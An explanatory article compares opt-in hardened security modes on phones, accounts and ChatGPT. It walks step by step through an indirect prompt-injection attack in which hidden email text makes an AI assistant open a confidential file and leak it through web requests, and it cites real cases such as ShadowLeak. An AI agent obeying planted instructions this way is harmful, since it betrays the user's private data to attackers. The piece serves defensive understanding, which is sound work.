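# Opt-in hardened modes for AI agents: giving up features to reduce the attack surface

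## How an AI agent can be made to leak data, and what a hardened mode does about it

A hardened mode is an optional setting that removes or restricts a fixed set of a product's features so that an attacker has less to exploit. Apple offers one for its phones and computers, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2026. Both companies call theirs Lockdown Mode. Apple's protects a device against spyware, while OpenAI's limits the ways ChatGPT could send a user's private data to a stranger. Such modes are meant for a small group of people, including journalists, dissidents, officials and executives, who have reason to expect a skilled attacker and will accept a less capable product in exchange for protection.

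ChatGPT needs a setting like this because it can now work as an *AI agent* as well as answer questions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model configured within a control loop, an interface, a stored state and a set of permissions. In the loop, the model proposes a step, such as searching the mailbox, opening a file or fetching a web page. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model as more text, which the model uses to choose the next step. Links to other services, called *connectors*, let the agent read from or write to email, calendars and file storage.

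The permissions matter most for security. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) points out that an agent inherits any authority available in its environment, such as stored passwords or network access, and keeps it during tasks that need none of it. A system's *attack surface* is the set of features, inputs and channels through which an attacker can act on it. A chatbot without tools has a small one. Each connector enlarges it because strangers may be able to write to the connected service, data can leave through it, or, as with email, both.

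### Planted instructions

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which a third party plants text in content an AI system reads, and the system follows that text as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database.

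Usage has since changed, and many writers now distinguish a direct form, in which the person at the keyboard types the malicious instruction, from an indirect one. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some part $M_a \subset X_e$, where $X_e$ is all the external content the agent takes in. The attacker has no right to direct the agent, yet $M_a$ reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. Willison calls the direct form jailbreaking and considers it a different problem. The distinction is useful because a jailbreaker is trying to get around the vendor's rules, whereas in the indirect form, which hardened modes address, the user is the victim.

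Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early full account of indirect prompt injection. The paper showed that an attacker with no access to a system could steer it by placing text where the system was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chat among other products. Until then, most people had assumed that a model's prompts came only from its user.

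*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why a language model can follow a stranger's instructions. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers could eliminate SQL injection by passing user input in a form that the engine can never read as a command. A language model receives both as a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model still has no built-in separation between the two. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with privileges that an outsider may always be able to exploit by tricking it.

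How often prompt injection works depends a good deal on the model and its setting. Goel built a bare agent on GPT-5.1, now an older model, and planted instructions in files that it had to read. With no defences in place, the agent followed them in nine runs out of ten. Commercial products do much better. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a command inserted into a Wikipedia article, and smarter models have become less vulnerable to them. Attackers have responded with messages that resemble a confidence trick, with a plausible errand, some office jargon and an assurance that somebody has already approved the request. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

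### A theft by email, step by step

Suppose a lawyer has connected an AI assistant to a work mailbox and the firm's file storage. An opponent in a lawsuit wants to know how much the lawyer's client would settle for. Stealing this figure takes five steps, and each works only if a certain condition is met.

1. The opponent sends the lawyer a dull-looking message that contains additional text in a size or colour no human reader will notice. This needs only an email address and a mailbox that accepts mail from strangers.
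2. The lawyer asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The assistant loads the whole message, hidden text included. This needs a connector that passes on content the lawyer cannot see.
3. The model takes the hidden text as part of its task. The boundary between data and instructions has failed.
4. The agent searches the storage for the settlement file and opens it. This needs permission to read far more than a summary of one day's mail requires.
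5. The agent requests a web page from a server that the opponent runs, and writes passages from the file into the address of the request. This needs a connection to the open internet. The server records every address it receives, so the opponent only has to read the log.

The last step is *exfiltration*, which means moving private data to where an attacker can read it. Any route that information can take out of a system is an *outbound channel*, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. Even a web request meant only to fetch something is an outbound channel, because it sends out the address being requested.

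Researchers at the security firm Radware demonstrated almost exactly this sequence in 2025 against Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from the web or from a user's own inbox. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that the victim only had to ask for a summary of the day's messages, without ever opening the malicious email. OpenAI's servers sent the request that carried the data, so the victim's employer would have found no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw that summer, and Radware saw no sign that criminals had used it. OpenAI later published a 2025 email attack that also used a corporate restructuring as its cover story. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests, the company reported.

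### The lethal trifecta

Willison identified three conditions that together make such a theft possible, and called the combination the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The lawyer's assistant meets all three, and removing any one of them stops the theft.

One defence is to remove the private data by giving the assistant only a mailbox for public enquiries and no file storage. The hidden text still arrives and the model may still obey it, but there is nothing worth stealing at step 4. A second is to remove the untrusted content, so that the assistant reads only documents that the lawyer wrote. It can then search every file in the firm and browse the web, since an opponent has no way to get instructions to it. This is hard to arrange for email, because other people can write to a mailbox. The third is to leave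 both in place and block the outbound channel. The assistant can still read the message, obey it, open the settlement file and compose the request, but it can't send the request.

In that last case the attack fails only to get the data out. The planted text can still distort what the lawyer reads, for instance by making the summary present a fraudulent invoice as urgent. The trifecta explains data theft but doesn't cover every harm that prompt injection can do.

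It does explain the repairs that vendors make. Willison's 2025 post lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had found thefts of this kind, among them Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat, Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. In almost every case, the vendor responded by blocking the route through which data could leave. OpenAI's engineers reason similarly, using two terms from conventional security work: an attacker needs a *source* (a way to influence the system) and a *sink* (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Willison (2026) considers the route out by far the easiest of the three elements to restrict without making the product much less useful, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts it.

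### Defences that usually work and controls that always apply

A vendor can try to break the chain at step 3, by making the model less likely to follow injected instructions, or at the steps around it, so that following them does no harm. Defences at step 3 are *probabilistic*, meaning that they only lower the chance that an attack works. They include training the model to refuse suspicious instructions and using a filter, often itself an AI model, to check incoming text for signs of an attack. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. It has less confidence in filters because, it says, a well-made injection is as hard to spot as a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do so. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that a filter makes attacks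 harder, since the attacker must now get past two systems, but that neither system comes with a guarantee.

A *deterministic control* is a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside the model. If the computer running the lawyer's assistant blocks every connection except to the mail server, the wording of the planted text doesn't affect what gets blocked, because the blocking software doesn't read it.

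For most people the probabilistic kind may be good enough. Its weakness shows when somebody keeps trying. Let $p$ be the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A filter that stops 95% of attacks leaves $p = 0.05$, so one message has a 5% chance of succeeding. With fourteen messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, and with sixty it is about 95%. If $p$ is cut to 1%, an attacker needs 69 messages for a 50% chance, which is still a week's work for one person. Willison likewise writes that in web security, 95% "is very much a failing grade".

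Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk. If a filter reliably recognises one style of attack, repeating it sixty times gains nothing. But attackers learn from their failures, and anyone can open an account with a commercial product, rehearse an attack there until it works, and send the target only the finished version. David C finds it somewhat reassuring that attackers usually have to refine an attack, since failed attempts can show up in a well-kept log. The target's log helps much less if the attacker refined the attack on their own account.

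Deterministic controls protect only the channels they cover. A rule against live web requests reliably blocks those requests but does nothing about a channel its designers overlooked, and Willison describes the ways for a tool to leak data as "almost limitless". OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says the mode substantially reduces risk but offers no guarantee, partly because features may combine in unforeseen ways. Engineers can permanently close a gap of this kind once they find it, but they cannot find and block every possible wording of a request.

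### Who has to reckon with a patient attacker

Whether sixty attempts are likely depends on who is attacking. Ordinary criminals look for a return across many victims. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that three in four of the phone infections the security company iVerify detected in 2026 were by criminals seeking passwords and cryptocurrency. An iVerify founder explained that an executive's password doesn't necessarily resell for more on the black market than an average employee's. An attacker who thinks this way has little reason to spend a month on one lawyer.

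A *high-risk user* is someone a capable attacker is likely to target because of who they are, what they do or what data they hold. In a leaflet, the NCSC lists people in politics, academia, journalism and the legal sector, and warns that attackers may go after their personal accounts and devices because these are easier targets. NCSC New Zealand's guidance for high-profile people adds community leaders and prominent members of a diaspora.

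Recent spyware cases show what such people can face. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, to hack the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector, who supports Serbia's student protests. Investigators had already counted at least 14 targets in Serbia that year. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) reports that one student's iPhone was infected in December 2025 and January 2026 through a flaw that required no action from its owner. Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that an advertising firm, allegedly hired by the spyware maker Candiru, used online adverts to infect the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists.

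The attackers in these cases targeted phones, using methods unrelated to AI agents. But the cases are evidence of the attackers' motive, budget and persistence, which would be the same if they targeted an agent that holds the same person's mail.

The two groups of victims are also less distinct than official lists suggest. iVerify, whose figures come from its own customers, found that Apple had sent warnings of spyware attacks to a limousine driver in Australia and the children of a bus driver in Ottawa. Prompt injection is not used only by specialists, either. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign whose emails contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. The security firm that found the campaign did not say how widespread it was.

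### What makes a setting a hardened mode

A hardened mode differs from other security measures in combining four features: somebody chooses to turn it on, it bundles several measures together, it removes useful functions, and its makers intend it for a minority of users.

Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* page shows all four. It calls the mode an "optional, extreme protection" for "the very few individuals" whom the most sophisticated attackers might target, and warns that the device will not work as usual. One switch blocks most message attachments, FaceTime calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days, and certain web technologies, among other things. Ordinary phone calls and plain text messages still work. These restrictions are bundled because an attacker needs only one open route, and few users would know which of thirty settings closes it. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode follows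 the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says most users do not need it, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it to people at elevated risk "due to who they are, what they work on" or the data they handle.

Unlike a hardened mode, default protections apply to everyone, so they have to leave the product useful to everyone. Willison argues that if ChatGPT needs a Lockdown Mode, its default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined data thief. That seems fair, as long as the claim is limited to sufficiently determined thieves. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

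A permission prompt covers one action at a time. When ChatGPT detects that it is about to send something from a conversation to a third party, it may show the user the data and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. These prompts interrupt other work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Goel lists approval fatigue among the drawbacks of this method. With a hardened mode, the user decides once, in advance, when they have time to think about it.

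Company-wide policy resembles a hardened mode more closely, since an employer can also disable a bundle of features by deterministic means. But the employer decides for the whole staff, and so has to weigh the loss of function across all of them. The two categories can overlap. In workplace versions of ChatGPT, an administrator can assign particular employees to Lockdown Mode, and those employees may have no say. This is still a hardened mode in the sense used here, because someone has picked out the people at risk and accepted a less capable product on their behalf.

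## The phone and account modes that came first, and their record

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022, and Google added a comparable mode to Android in 2025. Apple's has been available long enough for researchers to observe real attackers encountering it. Those attackers mostly use *mercenary spyware*, which private companies develop and sell to governments. It can copy a phone's messages, contacts and location history.

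Spyware gets onto a phone through an *exploit*, which is data or code crafted to take advantage of a programming error. Phones isolate each app, so one exploit is seldom enough and attackers link several into a chain. Citizen Lab's *Predator in the Wires* (2023) describes a chain that used three flaws against an Egyptian politician. One let a web page run the attacker's code inside the browser, another gave that code the powers of the operating system's core, and the third bypassed the check for a valid software signature. A phone maker can't fix flaws it hasn't found, but it can reduce the number of places where a stranger's data reaches code that may contain them. Apple's mode does this, mostly at the start of the chain.

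### The ways in that Apple's Lockdown Mode closes

A phone often processes an incoming attachment before its owner looks at it, for instance to draw a preview. Each file format needs its own decoding software, and a flaw in any decoder can allow a *zero-click* exploit, which works without any action by the victim. Apple's mode blocks most attachment types in Messages, so those decoders never receive the file. It also removes link previews. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *How to* guide for iPhone users, links also stop being clickable, so the reader has to copy the text into a browser. Certain images, videos and audio files still get through, which leaves some risk. One step of PWNYOURHOME, an exploit that NSO Group's customers used from October 2022, relied on images sent through iMessage.

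The web restrictions mainly affect how the browser runs code. Web pages contain programs written in JavaScript, and browsers speed them up with *just-in-time* (JIT) compilation, which translates the busiest parts into machine code while the page is open. This requires memory that the browser can both write to and execute, which an attacker also needs. The compiler also relies on assumptions about the program's data that a hostile page can try to break. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* lists JIT compilation among the technologies that the mode disables. The browser can still run the same JavaScript, but more slowly. EFF adds that the mode turns off WebAssembly, another way for pages to run fast compiled code, and web fonts, another file format that the browser has to decode.

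Several recent exploit chains began with browser flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes one that several spyware vendors and suspected state-backed groups used from November 2025, in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. It first exploited memory errors in the JavaScript engine of Apple's Safari browser. Disabling JIT compilation doesn't remove that engine, so attackers may still be able to exploit some of its flaws. A user can also exempt a trusted website or app from the web restrictions, which brings back whatever risk that site or app carries.

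Calls and invitations give strangers another way to make a phone process data. The phone has to handle an incoming FaceTime call before anyone answers it, which is why the mode blocks unfamiliar callers. It treats invitations to Apple services in much the same way, including invitations to manage someone's smart home. The smart-home rule matters because the PWNYOURHOME exploit began with HomeKit, Apple's smart-home software. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) found that the exploit appeared to work even on phones whose owners had never set up a home. Those owners had no reason to think of HomeKit as a risk, so they were unlikely to look for a setting to disable it.

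An attacker who has the phone in hand, as at a border crossing or a police station, can plug in a tool that attacks the software handling the wired connection, even if the phone is locked. With the mode on, an iPhone must be unlocked before it will connect to a computer or accessory, and a Mac laptop also requires the user's explicit approval. This restriction no longer helps once the phone is unlocked. EFF warns that the mode doesn't protect someone whose phone is in another person's hands, and recommends a strong passcode.

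When the Egyptian politician opened a website that didn't use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, a device in his mobile network silently redirected his browser to a page carrying the exploit. Anyone who controls a café's Wi-Fi could attempt something similar. Apple's mode therefore stops a phone from joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically. It also turns off 2G, an old mobile standard that makes it easier for a fake phone mast to pose as a real one. Neither measure would have stopped the redirection in Egypt, which took place inside the phone company's own network, so only the mode's browser restrictions could have blocked the exploit.

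Apple also prevents users in the mode from installing new configuration profiles, which are files that can change many of a phone's settings at once. Employers use them to manage staff phones, and an attacker could use one to take control of a phone without exploiting a bug. Profiles installed before the user turned on the mode stay in place, and an employer that already manages the phone can continue to do so.

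As of June 2026, Apple's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions did not include Siri or Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features. The list may be incomplete, since EFF found that the mode also stops the phone from filling in login codes received by text message, a restriction Apple doesn't list. But no published evidence suggests that the mode limits what Siri can read or do.

### Android's version adds more than it removes

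Google's Advanced Protection Mode, a phone setting that arrived with Android 16, is easy to confuse with the company's older Advanced Protection Program, which covers Google accounts. EFF warns against confusing either of them with Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts files stored in iCloud. Google's *Advanced Protection Mode* page for developers gives journalists and activists as examples of the phone setting's intended users.

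One switch turns on the whole set of measures. The table gives those that most directly close a way in.

| What Android's mode does | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|
| Blocks apps from unknown sources, and updates to such apps | Spyware that the victim installs in the belief that it is something else |
| Turns off Chrome's JavaScript optimiser and its advanced graphics interface, WebGPU | Flaws in some of the browser's most complex code |
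| Turns on memory tagging for supported apps and phones | Exploits that work by corrupting an app's memory |
| Limits new USB connections to charging while the phone is locked | Tools plugged into a seized phone |
| Restarts a phone that has stayed locked for 72 hours | Data that the phone leaves readable between restarts |
| Turns off 2G and WEP, an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption | Fake phone masts, and networks whose encryption is easy to break |
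| Makes Chrome use HTTPS wherever it can | Redirection by whoever runs the network |

The mode also screens calls, warns about links from unknown senders and locks the phone when its movements suggest a theft. EFF sorts the measures into features that were previously off, features the user can no longer turn off, and new features. Relatively few remove anything a typical owner would miss, and EFF concludes that the mode improves security "without drastically altering day-to-day use". Apple's mode gives up more functionality. Protection on Android varies by phone, because memory tagging needs hardware that appeared on Google's Pixel 8 in 2023 and that other makers adopted later.

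Users of Android's Advanced Protection can't switch off one measure and keep the rest. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* presents this as a defence against "accidental or malicious disablement". For example, a caller posing as technical support can't talk a user into turning off only the block on unknown apps. But someone who needs a single incompatible app has to give up the whole mode, whereas Apple lets users exempt a particular website and keep the other protections.

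*Intrusion logging* has no counterpart in Apple's list. Users who turn on the mode can choose to have the phone back up encrypted records of its activity to a Google account, so that an expert can examine them after a suspected attack. The backup matters because spyware tampers with the records on the phone. Citizen Lab found that versions of Pegasus from 2022 deleted more from an iPhone's log files than earlier ones had. Two of the spyware programs Google found in the DarkSword attacks also deleted crash reports. These examples are from iPhones, but Android spyware makers have the same reason to destroy evidence. Logging makes it harder for an attacker to stay hidden, but it doesn't stop the attack.

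Android also lets apps check whether the mode is on and receive a notice when that changes. In its sample code, Google suggests that apps respond by disabling risky features and asking for stronger proof of identity. A messaging app could, for example, stop opening attachments from strangers. The mode can therefore extend to apps that Google didn't write, if their developers add support for it. On Android 16, users can see which apps have checked. This matters because an app that finds the mode on can infer that the user expects an attack.

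### Android 17 and software that operates the screen

Android's *accessibility interface* lets an app read the screen and tap and type for the user. People with disabilities depend on it for screen readers, Braille displays and voice control. Developers of automation tools, password managers and launchers (home screen replacements) have also used it to get around limits that Android places on ordinary apps.

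Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) explains how banking malware uses the same powers. The malicious app draws a false login page over the bank's real app, records what the victim types, and approves its own payments. Google has tried to limit use of the accessibility interface before. In 2017 it told developers to justify their use of it or risk having their apps removed from its app store, but relented after they protested. From November 2021 it required developers to submit a form.

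Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode. Only apps that count as accessibility tools can get the permission, and the system revokes it from any other app that already has it. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a test with dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating bubble. With the mode on, the reporters couldn't grant dynamicSpot the permission on a phone running the Android 17 beta, but the app still worked on a phone running Android 16.

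The restriction also affected security software. Bitdefender tells customers that the Web Protection, Chat Protection and App Anomaly Detection features of its Android security app can't work properly in the mode, because all three need the accessibility interface. Customers who use the mode have to rely on Google's own protections against dangerous websites and scam messages, which remain on.

Whether the rule applies to an app depends on the app's purpose, not on whether it is malicious. Software that reads the screen to fill in forms needs the same permission as malware that reads the screen to empty an account. The rule would also apply to another company's AI agent if it used this interface to operate a phone, unless the agent qualified as an accessibility tool. An assistant built into the operating system might not need the interface.

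### Modes that protect the sign-in

An attacker who can sign in to an account does not need to infect a phone or plant instructions for an agent. Some opt-in modes therefore leave a product's features unchanged and change how its owner proves their identity.

Google's Advanced Protection Program protects an account against harmful downloads and *phishing*, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering a password on a false login page. Joining requires a *security key*, which is a small physical device, or a *passkey*, which is a cryptographic key stored on a phone, a computer or a security key. Both work only on the genuine website, so an attacker can't collect anything useful even with a perfect copy of Google's login page. Turning off Android's Advanced Protection Mode doesn't remove someone from the program, and some of its protections may stay on.

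OpenAI launched a similar setting on April 30, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) says it covers ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. The setting disables passwords, and Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* reports that users must register two passkeys, two security keys or one of each. Anyone can enrol, even on the free plan, although a pair of physical keys costs $68 at OpenAI's discounted price. Sign-in sessions expire sooner, which gives a thief less time to use the account from a stolen laptop. Users get an alert at each new login and can see which devices are signed in. OpenAI also stops using their conversations to train its models.

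Stricter recovery is the greater sacrifice. Most services let people who have forgotten a password regain access through a message to their email address or phone. Anyone who has taken over that email account or phone number can do the same, so OpenAI disables both routes. Users must rely on a spare passkey, a spare security key or a recovery key. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access, so someone who loses all of these loses the account permanently.

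High-risk users may face that danger even if they are careful. Police searching a journalist's flat, for example, could take the phone, the laptop and both security keys. Keeping a spare key at another address solves the problem, if the journalist thinks of it beforehand. The setting is optional for most users, but since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required it for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security specialists its most capable and permissive models for cyber work. Organisations in the programme can instead show that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

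Neither company's account mode would have helped the lawyer in the earlier example, whose own assistant was properly signed in. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits what ChatGPT may send to strangers, but it doesn't stop someone with the password from reading the conversations. A person at high risk therefore has reason to use both kinds of mode. Stolen access has also become more valuable as people connect other services to their AI accounts. According to Axios, attackers used a compromised account with an outside AI service to get into internal systems at Vercel, a web hosting company.

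### What happened when spyware met Apple's mode

The strongest evidence comes from the Egyptian case. Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament, announced in March 2023 that he would run for president. Between May and September, somebody repeatedly tried to infect his phone with Predator, spyware made by Cytrox. Citizen Lab attributed the attack to the Egyptian government with high confidence. Predator had infected his phone once before, in September 2021, about two and a half minutes after he read a text message. Apple's mode did not exist then, but he had it on in 2023, and SecurityWeek quotes Citizen Lab researcher Bill Marczak as seeing no evidence that the new attempts had succeeded.

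Citizen Lab and Google also obtained the exploit chain and reported it to Apple, whose security engineers confirmed that the mode blocks this attack. They also confirmed that it blocks BLASTPASS, a zero-click exploit that Citizen Lab had disclosed shortly before. This is stronger evidence than one man's phone because it rests on knowledge of how the attacks worked, not on a count of who escaped infection.

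Attackers later reused the browser flaw from the Predator chain. Google's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes hacked websites that served an exploit for it to iPhone visitors in November 2023 and February 2024. Apple's mode protected visitors from the exploit, but so did the current version of iOS 16, which didn't require them to give up any features. The mode had offered protection that no update did earlier, when Eltantawy's attackers were using the flaw and Apple did not yet know about it.

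The evidence from PWNYOURHOME is more ambiguous. For a short time, people with the mode on received a warning whenever someone tried the exploit against them, and Citizen Lab never saw it succeed on such a phone. The warnings then stopped. Citizen Lab had no indication that NSO Group had abandoned the exploit, and suspected that NSO had learned to detect the mode and avoid triggering the warnings. But Citizen Lab also found no infected phones running iOS 16.1 or later, with or without the mode. The mode first appeared in iOS 16, so phones with it were known to be vulnerable only for the few weeks between those two releases. The warnings show that the mode interfered with the exploit, but the absence of infections may be due as much to software updates as to the mode.

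Google has since found spyware designed to avoid phones in Apple's Lockdown Mode. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1. A surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in February 2025. A suspected Russian espionage group had it by that summer, and by the end of the year criminals were using it to steal cryptocurrency from visitors to fake financial websites. The kit stops if it detects Lockdown Mode or private browsing, which keeps pages out of the browser's history but isn't meant to block exploits. This suggests that the kit's makers were avoiding cautious people, who might notice an attack and report it, and that the exploits might have worked on some of them. Either way, the kit didn't attack phones on which it detected Lockdown Mode, though another attacker could remove that check.

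In March 2026 Apple said that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) also quotes Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of the security lab at Amnesty International, who said that his team had seen no evidence of one either. Amnesty's statement carries more weight because it investigates infections independently and has no product to sell. But neither Apple nor Amnesty can count infections that nobody detected, and the record is stronger evidence if many of the people attacked had the mode on.

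Lockdown Mode can be beaten under some conditions. On November 3, 2026, a security team called Calif published a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken with the mode on, meaning it had removed Apple's restrictions on what software the phone will run. Adorno (2026), in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, reports that the attack used a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing system for nearby devices, and that the phone's user had to accept the file. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, adds that the attack survived an update to iOS 27.2. Calif has kept the method private and has been reporting such flaws to Apple.

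This demonstration shows the limit of closing a fixed list of routes, since Apple's list restricts attachments in Messages but has nothing about AirDrop. It doesn't contradict what Apple said in March, because a demonstration by researchers is not a mercenary spyware attack, and an attack that needs the victim to accept a file from somebody nearby is much less useful to a spy than a zero-click one.

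### What carries over to AI agents

The idea that transfers best to agents is limiting what strangers can reach. A FaceTime caller whom the user has never called can't send any data to the phone, even harmless data. An agent's owner could similarly let the agent read mail only from people the owner has written to. This would have protected the lawyer from an unknown sender, but not from a colleague whose account the opponent had taken over.

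Citizen Lab drew a related lesson from PWNYOURHOME, an exploit that used HomeKit and iMessage together. An attacker could reach both through the same address, so the researchers advised developers to treat everything reachable through a single identifier as one attack surface. A work email address can likewise let a stranger send messages, calendar invitations and shared documents to the same assistant, and blocking planted instructions in only one of these would leave the others open.

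The comparison fails because different inputs are dangerous to phones and agents. Most of the phone restrictions work because an exploit needs a programming error, and errors are more likely in complicated code such as a JIT compiler or an image decoder. Apple can switch off the complicated code and leave the simple functions on. A phone in Lockdown Mode still receives plain text messages because they give an exploit very little to work with. Plain text is enough to attack an agent. The lawyer's assistant read the hidden instructions with software that had no bug, and no update could have fixed the problem the way Apple's updates made Coruna useless.

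People who attack AI agents also have less to lose than people who attack phones. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) reports Apple's estimate that mercenary spyware attacks often cost millions of dollars. An exploit stops working once Apple finds and fixes the flaw, so its owner has good reason to avoid a phone that might expose it. This probably explains part of the protection that Apple's mode gives. An instruction planted for an AI agent, however, is a paragraph of text. If the agent ignores it, the attacker can write another the same day, so they have little reason to avoid people who use a hardened mode.

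Investigators would also need different evidence. Citizen Lab reconstructed PWNYOURHOME largely from crashes the exploit caused. An agent that obeys a planted instruction opens a file and requests a web page without crashing, just as it does in legitimate work. Android's intrusion logging is still a useful model, but an agent's log would have to record what text the agent read before each action and where it sent data afterwards.

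Phones are starting to work as agents. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes an assistant that draws on the contents of Mail, Messages and Photos, and NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026) says that it can fetch information from other apps and act in them without the user opening them. It is not known whether a planted message could misdirect Siri AI on a phone in the mode, and Apple's list of restrictions doesn't settle the question. Apple (2026) recognised the general danger in a dispute with European regulators, when it objected to giving any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps without what it considers essential protections. Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rival assistants off its phones, but the risk it describes is real and applies to its own assistant too.

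Android 17's accessibility rule is the closest phone precedent for what an agent needs. The accessibility interface reads the screen and presses buttons as designed, so there was no flaw to repair. Google withdrew it from most apps because of what any app could do with it. An agent's web access and connectors can likewise leak data while working correctly. Removing them also blocks legitimate uses, as the Android rule did for Bitdefender's customers.

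## What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off and how it is enforced

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026, for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On June 4 it began extending the mode to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts. Some press reports mistakenly treat this expansion as the original launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* described the mode in June as a new setting, although Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) had covered it in February.

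In February, OpenAI intended Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. By June, it was also offering the mode for "moments when users are willing to trade" features for stricter limits, so a person might turn it on for a single sensitive task. Free accounts can also have it, though availability still varies by account.

### What the user gives up

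OpenAI lists six restricted features and has separate rules for connectors. Nearly all of these restrictions target the last step of the theft described earlier, when the lawyer's assistant sends passages from the settlement file to the opponent's server.

Web browsing still works, but only from a cache of page copies that OpenAI keeps inside its own network, so no request carrying stolen text can reach an attacker's server. Search results may therefore be out of date, incomplete or missing, which would be more noticeable to a reporter following an election count than to someone reading about an old court ruling.

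Loading an image from the web can leak data in the same way as loading a web page, because software has to request the image from the server that holds it. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT therefore can't retrieve images from the web and may not display any in ordinary answers. Users can still upload images and ask ChatGPT to generate new ones.

ChatGPT also can't download files for data analysis. A user who wants it to examine a public spreadsheet has to download the file and upload it themselves. This removes another way to send data out in a request. It also prevents planted text from making ChatGPT fetch a file of the attacker's choosing, though the user may still upload a file that contains planted text.

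Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode altogether, which for many people will be the greatest loss. Without deep research, ChatGPT can't compile long reports from many sources or do its more thorough shopping research. Without agent mode, it can't operate websites for the user, for example to fill in a form or make a booking. Radware's researchers used Deep Research for their theft, and agent mode gives a thief even more options because it can type stolen text into a form. OpenAI says that it disables a feature entirely when it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". This is probably why Lockdown Mode keeps a reduced form of browsing, which can use stored copies of pages, but not agent mode, which needs the live site for tasks such as making a booking.

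Canvas is a workspace where ChatGPT and the user edit documents and code together. Normally the user can let code written there connect to the internet. Lockdown Mode removes that option, so the code can't send data out, even if a manipulated answer might have led the user to allow it. A program that collects live exchange rates won't work, but one that draws a chart from figures already in the conversation should.

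The connector rules for personal and self-serve Business accounts resemble the browsing rule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, the mode allows connectors that use synced data (a copy made in advance) but blocks live access and anything that writes to the other service. ChatGPT can't look up a message that arrived after the last sync, send a reply or add an appointment to a calendar. Its Finances feature and shopping agents don't work either. The ban on writing closes the most obvious outbound channel, an email to the attacker. The ban on live access also limits what ChatGPT can read before anything could be sent, because it can search only the synced copy.

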